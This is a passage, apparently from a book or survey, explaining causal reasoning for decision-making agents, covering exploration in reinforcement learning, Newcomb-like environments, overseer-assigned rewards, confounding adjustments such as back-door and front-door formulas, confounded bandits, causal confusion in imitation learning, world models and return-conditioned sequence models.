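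Free water might also make rats press less by reducing their thirst. Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes a test called contingency degradation. In the 1990s, he and Anthony Dickinson used a version that deals with this problem. Rats learn two actions that earn different foods, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain. The experimenters then give them one of the foods for free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earns that food, whereas a general loss of appetite would affect both actions. Rats adjust their actions less after very long training.

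Researchers have adapted the test for people. Participants choose each second whether to press a space bar for a possible 25p, and after each two-minute block they judge how far pressing caused the rewards. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found that people's behavior does not always match these judgments.

Contingency is still only a measure of association. For Susan, the contingency between smoking and cancer is about 0.2, although smoking has no effect on cancer. In the rat experiments, contingency does measure a causal effect, because delivery of the reward depends only on the rat's action and a random number, so no hidden factor influences both the action and the reward.

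### Exploration as a randomised trial

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. One common method, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

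r is the reward just received, and s′ is the state that follows. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The last term is the highest estimated value of any action in the next state, and γ sets how much future reward counts.

If each decision stands alone, the last term drops out. For example, if Q(press) is 0.2 and α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.28, and no reward lowers it to 0.18. If α is 1 on the first try, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, Q(a) is exactly the average reward that has followed a.

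An average like this estimates the expected reward given the action, which is an associational value. Whether it is also a causal value depends on how the learner chose its actions. Let K stand for the background factors, such as whether the early stage of Coco's migraine has begun. Then, summing over the possible values of K:

P(o | a) = Σ P(K | a) × P(o | a and K)

If a coin toss determines the action, the action carries no information about K, so P(K | a) equals P(K). The sum then becomes the formula for P(o | do(a)).

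Suppose Coco tosses a coin every morning for 400 days and eats chocolate on the 200 days when it lands heads. On average, the early stage is present on 50 of those days, and she gets 0.9 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 75 migraines. On the 200 days without chocolate, she gets 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 55. Her average reward is 3 − 20 × 75/200 = −4.5 with chocolate and −20 × 55/200 = −5.5 without it. These are the causal values. The records of her ordinary behavior gave −8 with chocolate and −4 without it, which made abstaining look better.

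Reinforcement learners randomise because they need to try actions that don't currently look best. An epsilon-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, Q(a), but picks another at random with a small probability ε. A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), so its choices are nearly random when the temperature T is high, and it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when T is low.

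*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts reinforcement learning researchers, who have traditionally controlled how their data arise, often in a simulator, and could add as much variation as they liked, with economists. Economists usually study records of choices that people made for reasons the records may not show.

#### Too little exploration and missing information

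A learner that never explores can develop the kind of superstition that Skinner described. Suppose the reward arrives 30% of the time whatever the program does, and Q(press) and Q(rest) both start at zero. The program happens to press first and gets a reward. With α = 0.1, Q(press) rises to 0.1. Later failures shrink Q(press) but never bring it to zero, so a program that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will press forever. If it occasionally rested at random, it would learn that resting is rewarded just as often.

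Lack of exploration can also make a learner abandon a good action. If an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, half of all learners will get nothing on their first try. Those that already have a positive estimate for a worse action may never try the better one again.

A learner can also misjudge actions when the states it records leave out something that influences its choices. For example, a delivery robot can take a covered route or an open one. It rains on half of all days, and on either route 40% of deliveries are late in rain and 10% in dry weather. The robot has a rain sensor that leads it to take the covered route on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, but it keeps only one value for each route, regardless of the weather. In its experience, 37% of deliveries are late on the covered route and 13% on the open one, although the routes are equally good.

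Including rain in the recorded state would correct this, as would averaging only over days when the robot picked its route at random. A robot with no rain sensor couldn't base its choices on rain, so it would learn a fair average for each route, but it couldn't learn that one route was better in the rain.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Randomising each action doesn't help if the environment also responds to the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same way in either case. Careful driving will probably look better, because it prevents accidents and adds little travel time.

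Suppose a manufacturer sells many such cars and makes them all careful. Other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment correctly measured the effect of one careful day, but it held fixed other drivers' expectations, which a permanent policy would change.

Bell and colleagues model such cases as decision processes in which the reward can depend on the policy as well as the action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and predicts one box with that same probability. Taking one box pays 10 if he predicted one box and 0 if he predicted both. Taking both boxes pays 15 or 5. The average rewards are:

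- after taking one box: 10p
- after taking both: 10p + 5
- for the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Taking both boxes looks better by 5 at every value of p, the probability of taking one box, so a value-based learner shifts towards taking both. This lowers p, and as p falls from 1 to 0, the average reward falls from 10 to 5. For any fixed policy, the agent's action is no evidence about the forecast, because the predictor knows the policy but not how each random choice will turn out. The learner therefore values actions as CDT does, and does not account for its policy's effect on the forecast.

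Programs that adjust p directly can go wrong in the same way. A standard policy-gradient method compares the rewards of sampled actions to estimate how changing p would affect the average reward. Here the comparison gives 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, so the method lowers p. The true slope of the average reward is +5, because raising p also makes the predictor more likely to fill the box.

#### What value-based learners can settle on

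Bell and colleagues study learners that keep exploring, estimate action values accurately once their policy settles, and eventually almost always take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one, meaning here that while the policy stays the same, no action would do better than those it takes. If another action would do better, the learner would eventually estimate its value as higher and switch to it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on the policy that earns the most.

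Exploring less can help the learner. If it stops trying the second box early enough, it may never discover the extra 5 and can go on taking one box and earning 10.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In one version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 if Death goes to the other city and 0 if he comes to hers, and Death can predict the probabilities with which she chooses each city but not the choice itself. Choosing each city half the time is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on it because it always favors one action. In a variant with uneven rewards, softmax learners reliably found the best mixture, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

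Some learners may never settle. Bell and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw, but paper would then look better, and once the agent switched to paper, scissors would look better. In the experiments, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle in this game, but haven't proved it.

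#### Predictors that foresee the action

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor not knowing the agent's random choices. If he instead predicts the action itself with 90% accuracy, even when the agent explores, then with the original boxes a learner's average rewards will approach EDT's values of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so it will learn to take one. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports consistent results. In its experiments, basic learners in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility. The paper suggests investigating techniques from CDT for situations where that is undesirable.

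A learner that averages the rewards following each action has no fixed decision theory. Its averages favor the action that CDT recommends if the predictor can't foresee its random exploratory choices, and the action that EDT recommends if the predictor can. A program's random numbers usually come from a formula and a starting value, so a predictor with a copy of both could foresee every such choice.

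### Learning the value of a whole policy

Assigning values to policies instead of actions avoids the loss in Newcomb's problem. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies generally show that learners that value policies end up with the one that has the highest evidential expected utility. In their example, such a learner would compare an average reward of 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both. For self-driving cars, the learner would have to keep each policy in place long enough for other drivers to get used to it, which would be slow and possibly dangerous.

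In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions under uncertainty in which an agent can consider several models of the world without assigning probabilities to them. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

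In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy A reads the agent's probability p of taking one box, and predicts one box with probability p(2A − 1) + (1 − A). The average payoff of the policy is:

10 × [p(2A − 1) + 1 − A] + (1 − p)

Increasing p, the probability of taking one box, changes the expected reward by 20A − 11 times the increase, where A is the predictor's accuracy. Always taking one box is therefore best when A is above 0.55, and always taking both is best when it is below that. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. With a perfect predictor, this meant taking one box and earning $10 instead of taking both and earning $1.

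The researchers gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to calculate the best policy and didn't learn it from reward. The agent had no uncertainty about how the problem worked, so the result doesn't depend on worst-case reasoning either. The researchers say that EDT would also take one box here, but for the wrong reason, because it misrepresents the causal structure. Their experiment can't test this claim because it records only choices and payoffs. In another experiment they report, the agent does learn from its rewards, but the environment doesn't respond to its policy.

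### When an overseer assigns the reward

So far, the reward has been whatever was in the boxes. A designer could instead have an overseer, either a person or a program, score each choice. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise such a score. The overseer can estimate each action's utility using either EDT's conditional probabilities or CDT's interventional ones. The agent can also follow either theory to maximise the score, and its theory may differ from the overseer's.

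Oesterheld shows that the outcome depends on what the overseer looks at. If she sees how much money the agent got, the score reflects the actual contents of the boxes, and the agent's decision theory determines its choice. If she sees only which boxes the agent took, her own decision theory determines the choice. If the predictor is accurate, an overseer using EDT would give taking one box the higher score. Even an agent that follows CDT would then take one box, because its choice causes its score.

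| What the overseer sees | CDT agent, EDT overseer | EDT agent, CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The money | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Only the choice | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

If an overseer who believes in CDT sees only that the agent took both boxes, she agrees with evidential theorists that it probably got only $1,000. But if she scores it accordingly, she encourages it to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To encourage taking both boxes, she has to give a score that she knows is a poor estimate of what the agent achieved.

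Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and follows one of the two theories. He leaves open which theory existing learning algorithms follow. His analysis implies that if designers want the overseer's judgement to prevail, she would have to score each action before seeing its results, which would make the scores less accurate and could slow the agent's learning. If she bases her scores on both the action and its results, designers would need to make sure that she and the agent follow the same theory.

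## Estimating the effect of an action from recorded choices

A reinforcement learner can try actions and see what follows, but many agents have to choose without experimenting. Nobody can ethically make people smoke to see who gets cancer, and trials are expensive even when they are ethical. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites a survey of drug trials that found a median cost of $41,117 per patient. An agent that can't experiment has to rely on logged data, the records of an earlier decision-maker's actions and their results.

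The earlier decision-maker usually had reasons for her choices, and any reasons missing from the records may be confounders, like Susan's gene. Records can omit confounders even when they look complete. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee model a shop whose records include its state, the manager's action and the reward at every step, but not other factors that affect them, such as the manager's errors. The manager has two possible actions, and in every state the one that looks better in the records is actually worse, so a learner that fitted the records perfectly would always choose the worse action.

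### Comparing similar cases

The kidney-stone records mentioned earlier show the problem with real patients. Doctors treated 350 people with open surgery and 350 with a closed procedure, with these successes:

| | Open surgery | Closed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

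The closed procedure looked better overall, but surgery did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arose here because large stones are harder to treat and doctors tended to choose surgery for them. About three-quarters of the surgical patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who had the closed procedure.

Back-door adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients with similar stones and then averaging over the whole population. With z for the recorded background, here the size of the stone, it uses the same formula as for Coco's migraines:

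P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(z) × P(o | a, z)

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the estimated success rates are:

- surgery: 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 ≈ 0.83
- closed procedure: 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 ≈ 0.78

An agent recommending a treatment should therefore prefer surgery, if success is all that matters. EDT and CDT agree on this if the agent hasn't seen the patient's scans, for the same reason they agreed when Susan left her decision to a program.

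The formula is correct only if z blocks every back-door path, a requirement researchers call "no unmeasured confounder". If surgeons also avoided operating on frail patients, and the records didn't mention frailty, the adjusted estimate would still make surgery look better than it is. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) warn in *Causal Machine Learning* that assumptions like "no unmeasured confounder" are often impossible to test with the data at hand, and sometimes with any data.

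Adjusting for everything in the records can also mislead. Suppose two treatments work equally well, a coin decides who gets which, and half of all patients are frail. Everyone who had the first treatment returns for a check-up, but only frail patients return after the second. Among the patients who return, the second treatment will look worse, because everyone who had it is frail. Returning for the check-up is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, in this case treatment and frailty. Looking only at patients who return creates an association between the two that doesn't exist among all patients. The program in *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) finds the subgroups behind reversals like the kidney-stone one, but the user must make sure that none of the variables is a collider.

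#### Weighting the records

Inverse-probability weighting makes the same correction without calculating a success rate for each group. Each patient counts as 1 / P(a | z) patients, where P(a | z) is the probability that someone with her background got the treatment she did. With n patients in total, the formula is:

P(o | do(a)) = (1/n) × Σ 1 / P(a | z), summed over patients with action a and outcome o

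Only 87 of the 357 patients with small stones had surgery, so each of those 87 counts as about 4.1 patients. Each surgical patient with a large stone counts as about 1.3. The 81 successes with small stones and 192 with large stones become about 332 and 250, for a total of about 583 out of 700, which is 83% again.

This method requires a model of how the earlier decision-maker chose, not of how results depend on the background. This is convenient when the decision-maker was a program that stored the probability of each choice. If the program based its choices only on recorded information, there is also no unmeasured confounder.

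Weighting fails if some kind of patient never received a treatment, because the formula would then divide by zero. If only one of the 357 patients with small stones had undergone surgery, her result would represent all 357. The problem gets worse when an agent evaluates a sequence of decisions, because the weights multiply. If the earlier decision-maker had a 50% chance of agreeing with the agent's plan at each of ten steps, only about one record in a thousand would match the whole plan, and it would count 1,024 times.

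Neither method can correct for a cause that is missing from the records. When Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee apply weighting to a choice with a hidden confounder, the estimated average reward is 0 for an action whose true average is 0.4.

### When records can identify an effect

An effect is identifiable if the records and the agent's causal assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. More precisely, any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and would produce the same records must give the same effect. If two such models give different effects, collecting more records of the same kind won't show which is right. The effect of chocolate on Coco's migraines wasn't identifiable from her two migraine rates alone, because three different causal explanations fitted them.

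An effect can be identifiable even when a confounder is missing from the records. Suppose that Susan's gene is still unrecorded and still influences smoking and cancer as before, but that smoking now does some harm. Tar builds up in the lungs of 75% of smokers and, because of polluted air, 25% of non-smokers. It adds 10 percentage points to anyone's risk of cancer. The records show these rates:

| | Share of people | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
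|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Non-smokers | 68% | 17.6% | 7.6% |

Overall, 35% of smokers and about 10% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 25 percentage points. Most of this gap comes from the gene. Smoking raises the chance of tar by 50 points, and tar raises the chance of cancer by 10 points, so smoking itself raises the chance of cancer by 5 points.

Front-door adjustment recovers the 5 points without any information about the gene. It estimates the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combines them. With m for the intermediate step, here tar or no tar, and a′ running over both actions:

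P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(m | a) × [Σ P(o | m, a′) × P(a′)]

The part in square brackets is a back-door adjustment for the effect of tar. The gene influences tar only by influencing smoking, so comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers is enough:

- cancer with tar: 0.32 × 0.375 + 0.68 × 0.176 ≈ 0.24
- cancer without tar: 0.32 × 0.275 + 0.68 × 0.076 ≈ 0.14

The remaining step weights these by how often each action leads to tar:

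- smoking: 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.215
- abstaining: 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.14 = 0.165

If Susan took the recorded gap of 25 points as the effect of smoking, she would conclude that the danger outweighs her 10 units of pleasure. But a real effect of 5 points means a loss of only 5 units, so she should smoke.

The method depends on the strong assumptions that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that smoking and tar have no unrecorded common cause. If smoking added another 5 points of risk by some other route, the true effect would be 10 points, but the formula would still give 5.

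Judea Pearl's do-calculus extends this kind of reasoning to any causal graph. Its three rules for rewriting interventional probabilities give the conditions under which an agent may drop an observation, drop an intervention, or replace an intervention with an observation. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee explain, the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them turns an effect into a formula that uses only the records, no such formula exists for that graph. In that case, the agent has to make a further assumption, use a different kind of data or accept a less precise answer.

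#### Using someone else's randomness

One further source of information is an instrumental variable, which is something that changes people's actions but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that a tobacco company posts vouchers for free cigarettes to a random half of a large town with the same genes and tar as before. Among people who receive one, 52% smoke and 19.1% get cancer. Among the rest, 32% smoke and 18.1% get cancer. With z for receiving a voucher, the estimated effect is:

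[P(o | z) − P(o | no z)] / [P(a | z) − P(a | no z)] = 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05

This gives the same 5 points without any record of genes or tar. The vouchers act as a partial experiment because they were assigned at random.

The formula assumes that vouchers affect cancer only by making people smoke. If people spent the money they saved on alcohol, and this gave another 0.5% of them cancer, the estimate would rise to 7.5 points. Such errors grow when the instrument is weak. If the voucher persuaded only 1% of people to smoke, we would divide by 0.01, which multiplies any error in the cancer rates by 100.

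The result may also describe a different group from the one of interest. In this example, smoking adds the same risk for everyone. If the added risk varied, the formula would give the average effect among people who would smoke only if given a voucher, provided that the voucher deterred nobody from smoking. That average could differ from the effect on Susan, who enjoys smoking and might smoke without a voucher.

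#### Settling for a range

If none of these methods applies, an agent can still work out the best and worst cases. The smokers in the records show what happens when those people smoke, but nobody knows what would have happened if the non-smokers had smoked. Perhaps none of them would have had cancer, or perhaps all of them would. The limits are therefore:

P(a and o) ≤ P(o | do(a)) ≤ P(a and o) + P(not a)

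In the version with tar, the probability of cancer is between 0.112 and 0.792 if everyone smokes, and between 0.069 and 0.389 if everyone abstains. The effect of smoking might therefore be anything from preventing 28 cases per 100 people to causing 72. A range calculated this way for two actions is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so it can never prove on its own that an action does harm.

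Assuming that smoking never prevents cancer narrows the range to between 0 and 72 points. Even a wide range can be enough for a decision when the stakes are unequal. Someone who valued smoking at +80 on Susan's scale, for example, should smoke wherever in the range the true effect lies. An agent that can run only a few experiments could use such limits to rule out some actions and test only the rest.

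### Treating one's own inclination as data

An agent can also learn from the action it was about to take. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) illustrates this with a dishonest casino. A bandit is a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. The standard version treats every choice as an intervention, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly defines the actions as do(x).

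The casino has two machines. It has discovered that gamblers are drawn to one or the other depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently. The machines detect both conditions and pay less on the one that the gambler will naturally choose:

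| Gambler and lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | First machine | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Second machine | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Second machine | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | First machine | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time, whichever machine they play. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, and the casino passes.

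Records of ordinary play and results from the trial both show two identical machines. Together, they reveal a better way to play. Half of the people assigned to the first machine would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. To bring the average to 30%, the others must win w% of the time, where:

0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × w = 30

So w is 45. A gambler should notice which machine he is about to play and switch to the other one, which triples his chance of winning. The general rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

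E(Yₐ | inclination = x)

where Yₐ is the reward the agent would get from action a.

The calculation from two averages works because there are only two machines. With more machines, the agent can experiment within each inclination by pausing before it acts, noting what it was about to do, and then trying something else. Ordinary records already contain the results of people following their inclinations. Rawat points out that the algorithm in the 2015 paper estimates only those results from the records and learns the rest through play.

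Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, the total shortfall from the best possible choices. The standard method had an average regret of 150, which matches winning 30% of plays when 45% was possible. A version that took account of the gambler's inclination had a regret of 11, and adding the records of ordinary play reduced this to 0.94.

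In their second example, gamblers who choose the first machine win 40% of the time and those who choose the second win 15%, but in a randomised trial the second machine does slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. A gambler who always goes against his first inclination wins 45% of the time, more than he would by always playing the same machine.

#### Why the inclination helps

The gambler's inclination plays the same role as Susan's craving in the tickle defence. He can notice which machine attracts him, even though he can't tell how drink and lights are affecting him. Once he has noticed, EDT and CDT recommend the same choice, provided that no other hidden factor influences what he does.

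Noticing the craving made a difference only under EDT in Susan's case, because smoking was better for her with or without the gene. In the casino, a gambler's noticing his inclination makes a difference under both theories, because which machine is better depends on the hidden factors. The records of ordinary play don't show what happens when a gambler goes against his inclination, and the randomised results average over people with different inclinations.

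The example counts against choosing by an effect averaged over the whole population when the agent knows something relevant about itself. It doesn't refute CDT as most philosophers understand it, because Skyrms's formula uses the agent's current credences about the background, and a gambler who has noticed his inclination should already have updated them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that in such problems the best rule that uses the inclination never does worse than the best rule that ignores it. If no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the reward, the two rules do equally well.

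The inclination is informative only if it comes from the process that the hidden factors influence. If a program takes over from the gambler, its own first preference does not depend on whether he is drunk, and it will win 30% of the time unless it asks him which machine he was about to play. Automating a decision can therefore discard useful information. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a planning method for an agent that can consult a person only a limited number of times.

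The rule is useful only if the agent may act against the answer it is given. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical. It proposes using records of whether patients followed the treatment recommended to them, which also reveal something about the hidden differences between patients. The rule could also fail if a casino noticed that gamblers had started to switch and changed its payouts.

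### Imitators that copy the wrong cue

Some agents use records to copy the earlier decision-maker without estimating any effects. In imitation learning, a program learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine showed that giving such a program more information can make it act worse.

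Their main illustration is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each time. The light comes on one frame after she starts to brake and goes off one frame after she stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only two frames each time she brakes, so it matches her action in 98% of frames. But a car that follows this rule will never start braking. The driver braked because of pedestrians and traffic, and the light was an effect of her braking. If the camera's view didn't include the dashboard, a program trained on the recording would have to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

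De Haan and his colleagues reproduced the problem in standard control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the program's inputs. The programs still predicted the recorded actions well but performed worse when they had to act for themselves. To correct this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs. They then tested which subset was right by gathering information that the recordings lack, either by letting the program act and measuring its reward or by asking the expert what she would do in selected situations.

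### World models that respond too little to actions

A similar problem affects programs that plan. A world model is a program that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what it observes now and the action it takes. To plan, the agent tries out possible actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

Developers usually train a world model to predict recordings, and a model can do that well while almost ignoring the action. If a recorded robot arm kept moving in the same direction 95% of the time, a model that always predicted no change in direction would usually be right. But it would predict the same result for every action, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

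*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested for a related fault. The researchers took a recorded step, kept its beginning and end fixed, and varied the action they gave to the model. Under the model, the recorded result was more likely after some nearby actions than after the action that had produced it. In the simulator, those nearby actions led farther from that result. A planner using the model to reach it would therefore have picked a worse action.

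Their remedy adds a penalty during training. For each recorded step, the method finds a nearby action that gives a lower prediction error. If E is the prediction error, the penalty for a batch of steps is:

max(0, average of [E(recorded action) − E(alternative action)])

The model therefore loses points if, on average, it fits the recorded results better with the wrong actions. The method needs no new recordings. Added to a strong existing model, it raised the success rate from 82.0% to 95.8% on a hard version of a navigation task and from 66.2% to 72.4% on a hard version of a task with a cube. Other gains were much smaller. For example, another model's success rate on the easier navigation task rose from 94.0% to 94.2%. The researchers repeated the planning five times with each trained model but didn't retrain the models, so the smallest differences may be due to chance in training.

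Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, instead train the model to identify which action was taken. Given the situation before and after, the model has to pick the real action out from others that would have been plausible in the same situation. An older approach trains the model to estimate the action as a number, but this can miss useful information. In one of their examples, an agent draws a number from −2, −1, 1 and 2, and moves one or two steps depending on the number's size, ignoring its sign. The distance moved reveals the size of the number but not its sign, so the best single estimate is 0 whether the agent moved one step or two. A model trained to estimate the number therefore gains nothing by keeping track of distance, while a model that has to pick the right action can use distance to rule out numbers of the wrong size.

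Their model succeeded 60.8% of the time across five control tasks and two planning methods, compared with 51.5% for the base model and 53.9% for the version that estimates the action. They trained every model five times. The largest improvement was in catching a ball in a cup, where success with one planner rose from 38.1% to 58.0%. A rival method that changes the geometry of the model's internal representation did better on the cube task.

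#### Knowing when to trust the model

Even a model that responds to actions may be unreliable for actions that are rare in the recordings. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows that how realistic a prediction looks is a poor guide to its reliability. In one example, a model generates a sharp video of a robot arm reaching its target, but the action fails when the arm carries it out. A blurrier prediction from another model leads to the best available action.

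They propose a test that combines the model's error with a measure of how well the recordings cover the planner's choices. The measure uses the ratio

(probability that the planner takes the action) / (probability that the recorded decision-maker took it)

which is the weight from inverse-probability weighting. A decision passes if no well-covered alternative could be better by more than a set margin, after allowing for both sources of error. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed.

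The test also helps decide what to do next. If an action is rare in the recordings, giving those examples more weight in training can help. If it never occurs, reweighting can't help, so someone has to try the action and record the result. With the same data, the whole procedure reduced regret by 10–25% compared with the best cautious rule, which scores each action by a low estimate of its value.

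These results address poor coverage but not hidden confounders. Kim and colleagues assume that what followed an action in the recordings would also follow if the planner took it. If a human operator had steered the recorded robot in response to something outside the camera's view, the model's predicted effects of an action could include effects of what the operator saw, and the model could still pass the test.

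New experiments can address both problems. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu et al., 2026) describes video models that ignore a command such as "look up" because the recordings rarely include it while the character is walking. The method runs a simulator several times from the same state with different, randomly chosen actions. It then trains the model to predict what followed one action and to avoid predicting the most similar result of another. Since every run starts from the same state, the operator's hidden reasons can't explain the differences between them. A robot outside a simulator can't return to exactly the same state, so it would have to randomise its actions over many similar states.

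## Sequence models that choose actions by conditioning on success

A planner with a world model predicts the result of each action and then compares the results. Return conditioning skips the comparison and predicts the action directly. Developers start with logged data and add up the rewards in each recorded episode to get its return. They then train a model to predict what the recorded decision-maker did:

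P(action | state, return)

To turn this predictor into an agent, researchers enter a high return and carry out whatever action it predicts. In effect, they ask what an agent that did very well would have done. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model. Both are sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

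Fitting predictions to records is usually simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. But the actions that successful agents took are not always the ones most likely to succeed.

### Asking for a lucky result

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and −10 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9. If the recorded decision-maker chose at random in 1,000 episodes, the records will look roughly like this:

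| Return | Safe episodes | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |
| −10 | 0 | 475 |

All 25 episodes with a return of 10 were gambles, so P(gamble | return of 10) is 1. An agent with a target of 10 will gamble every time and lose 9 on average.

EDT and CDT would both choose the safe action. No confounder links the choice to the result, so the gamble is worth −9 whether the agent weights the results by P(o | a) or by P(o | do(a)). Return conditioning goes wrong because it uses the probability of the action given the result, instead of the result given the action. With s for the state and g for the return, Bayes' rule gives:

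P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The model weights each action by how often the recorded decision-maker took it and how often it then produced exactly the return g. The formula does not include how much the gamble loses when it fails.

A target of 1 would produce the safe action, but only because this gamble never returns exactly 1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that are equally common in the records. One always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time, but its losses make its average return −2.5. The third never returns 1. Two-thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 therefore used the safe action, and one-third used the gamble that sometimes returns 1. An agent with a target of 1 chooses in the same proportions, so its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.17.

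More data would only make the estimates of these proportions more precise. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the researchers increased the data twentyfold, to 5 million recorded steps, and the return-conditioned agent did no better. They prove that, even with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on a return of 10 raises the probability that the gamble wins from 0.05 to 1, so the agent cannot reliably achieve that return.

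ESPER replaces each episode's return with an average that luck can't affect. A neural network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training favors groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes groups that help predict what the environment does next. In the example with returns of 10 and −10, it should put all the gambles together, whether they won or lost. ESPER then labels every episode with its group's average return and trains a model to predict actions from the labels. The gambles would have the label −9 and the safe episodes the label 1, so a target of 1, the highest label, would select the safe action.

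In the researchers' tests, the best possible average score was 1. ESPER averaged 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.81 in 2048, while return conditioning averaged −0.02 and 0.57. Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method, matched ESPER at gambling but reached only 0.70 in 2048. ESPER also averaged 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent. How much it improved on return conditioning there is unclear, because the paper reports the return-conditioned agent's score as 0.8 in a table and as at most 0.2 in the text. ESPER's labels are still associational, so a confounder missing from the records could distort them.

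### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, identify three conditions under which an agent gets close to its target:

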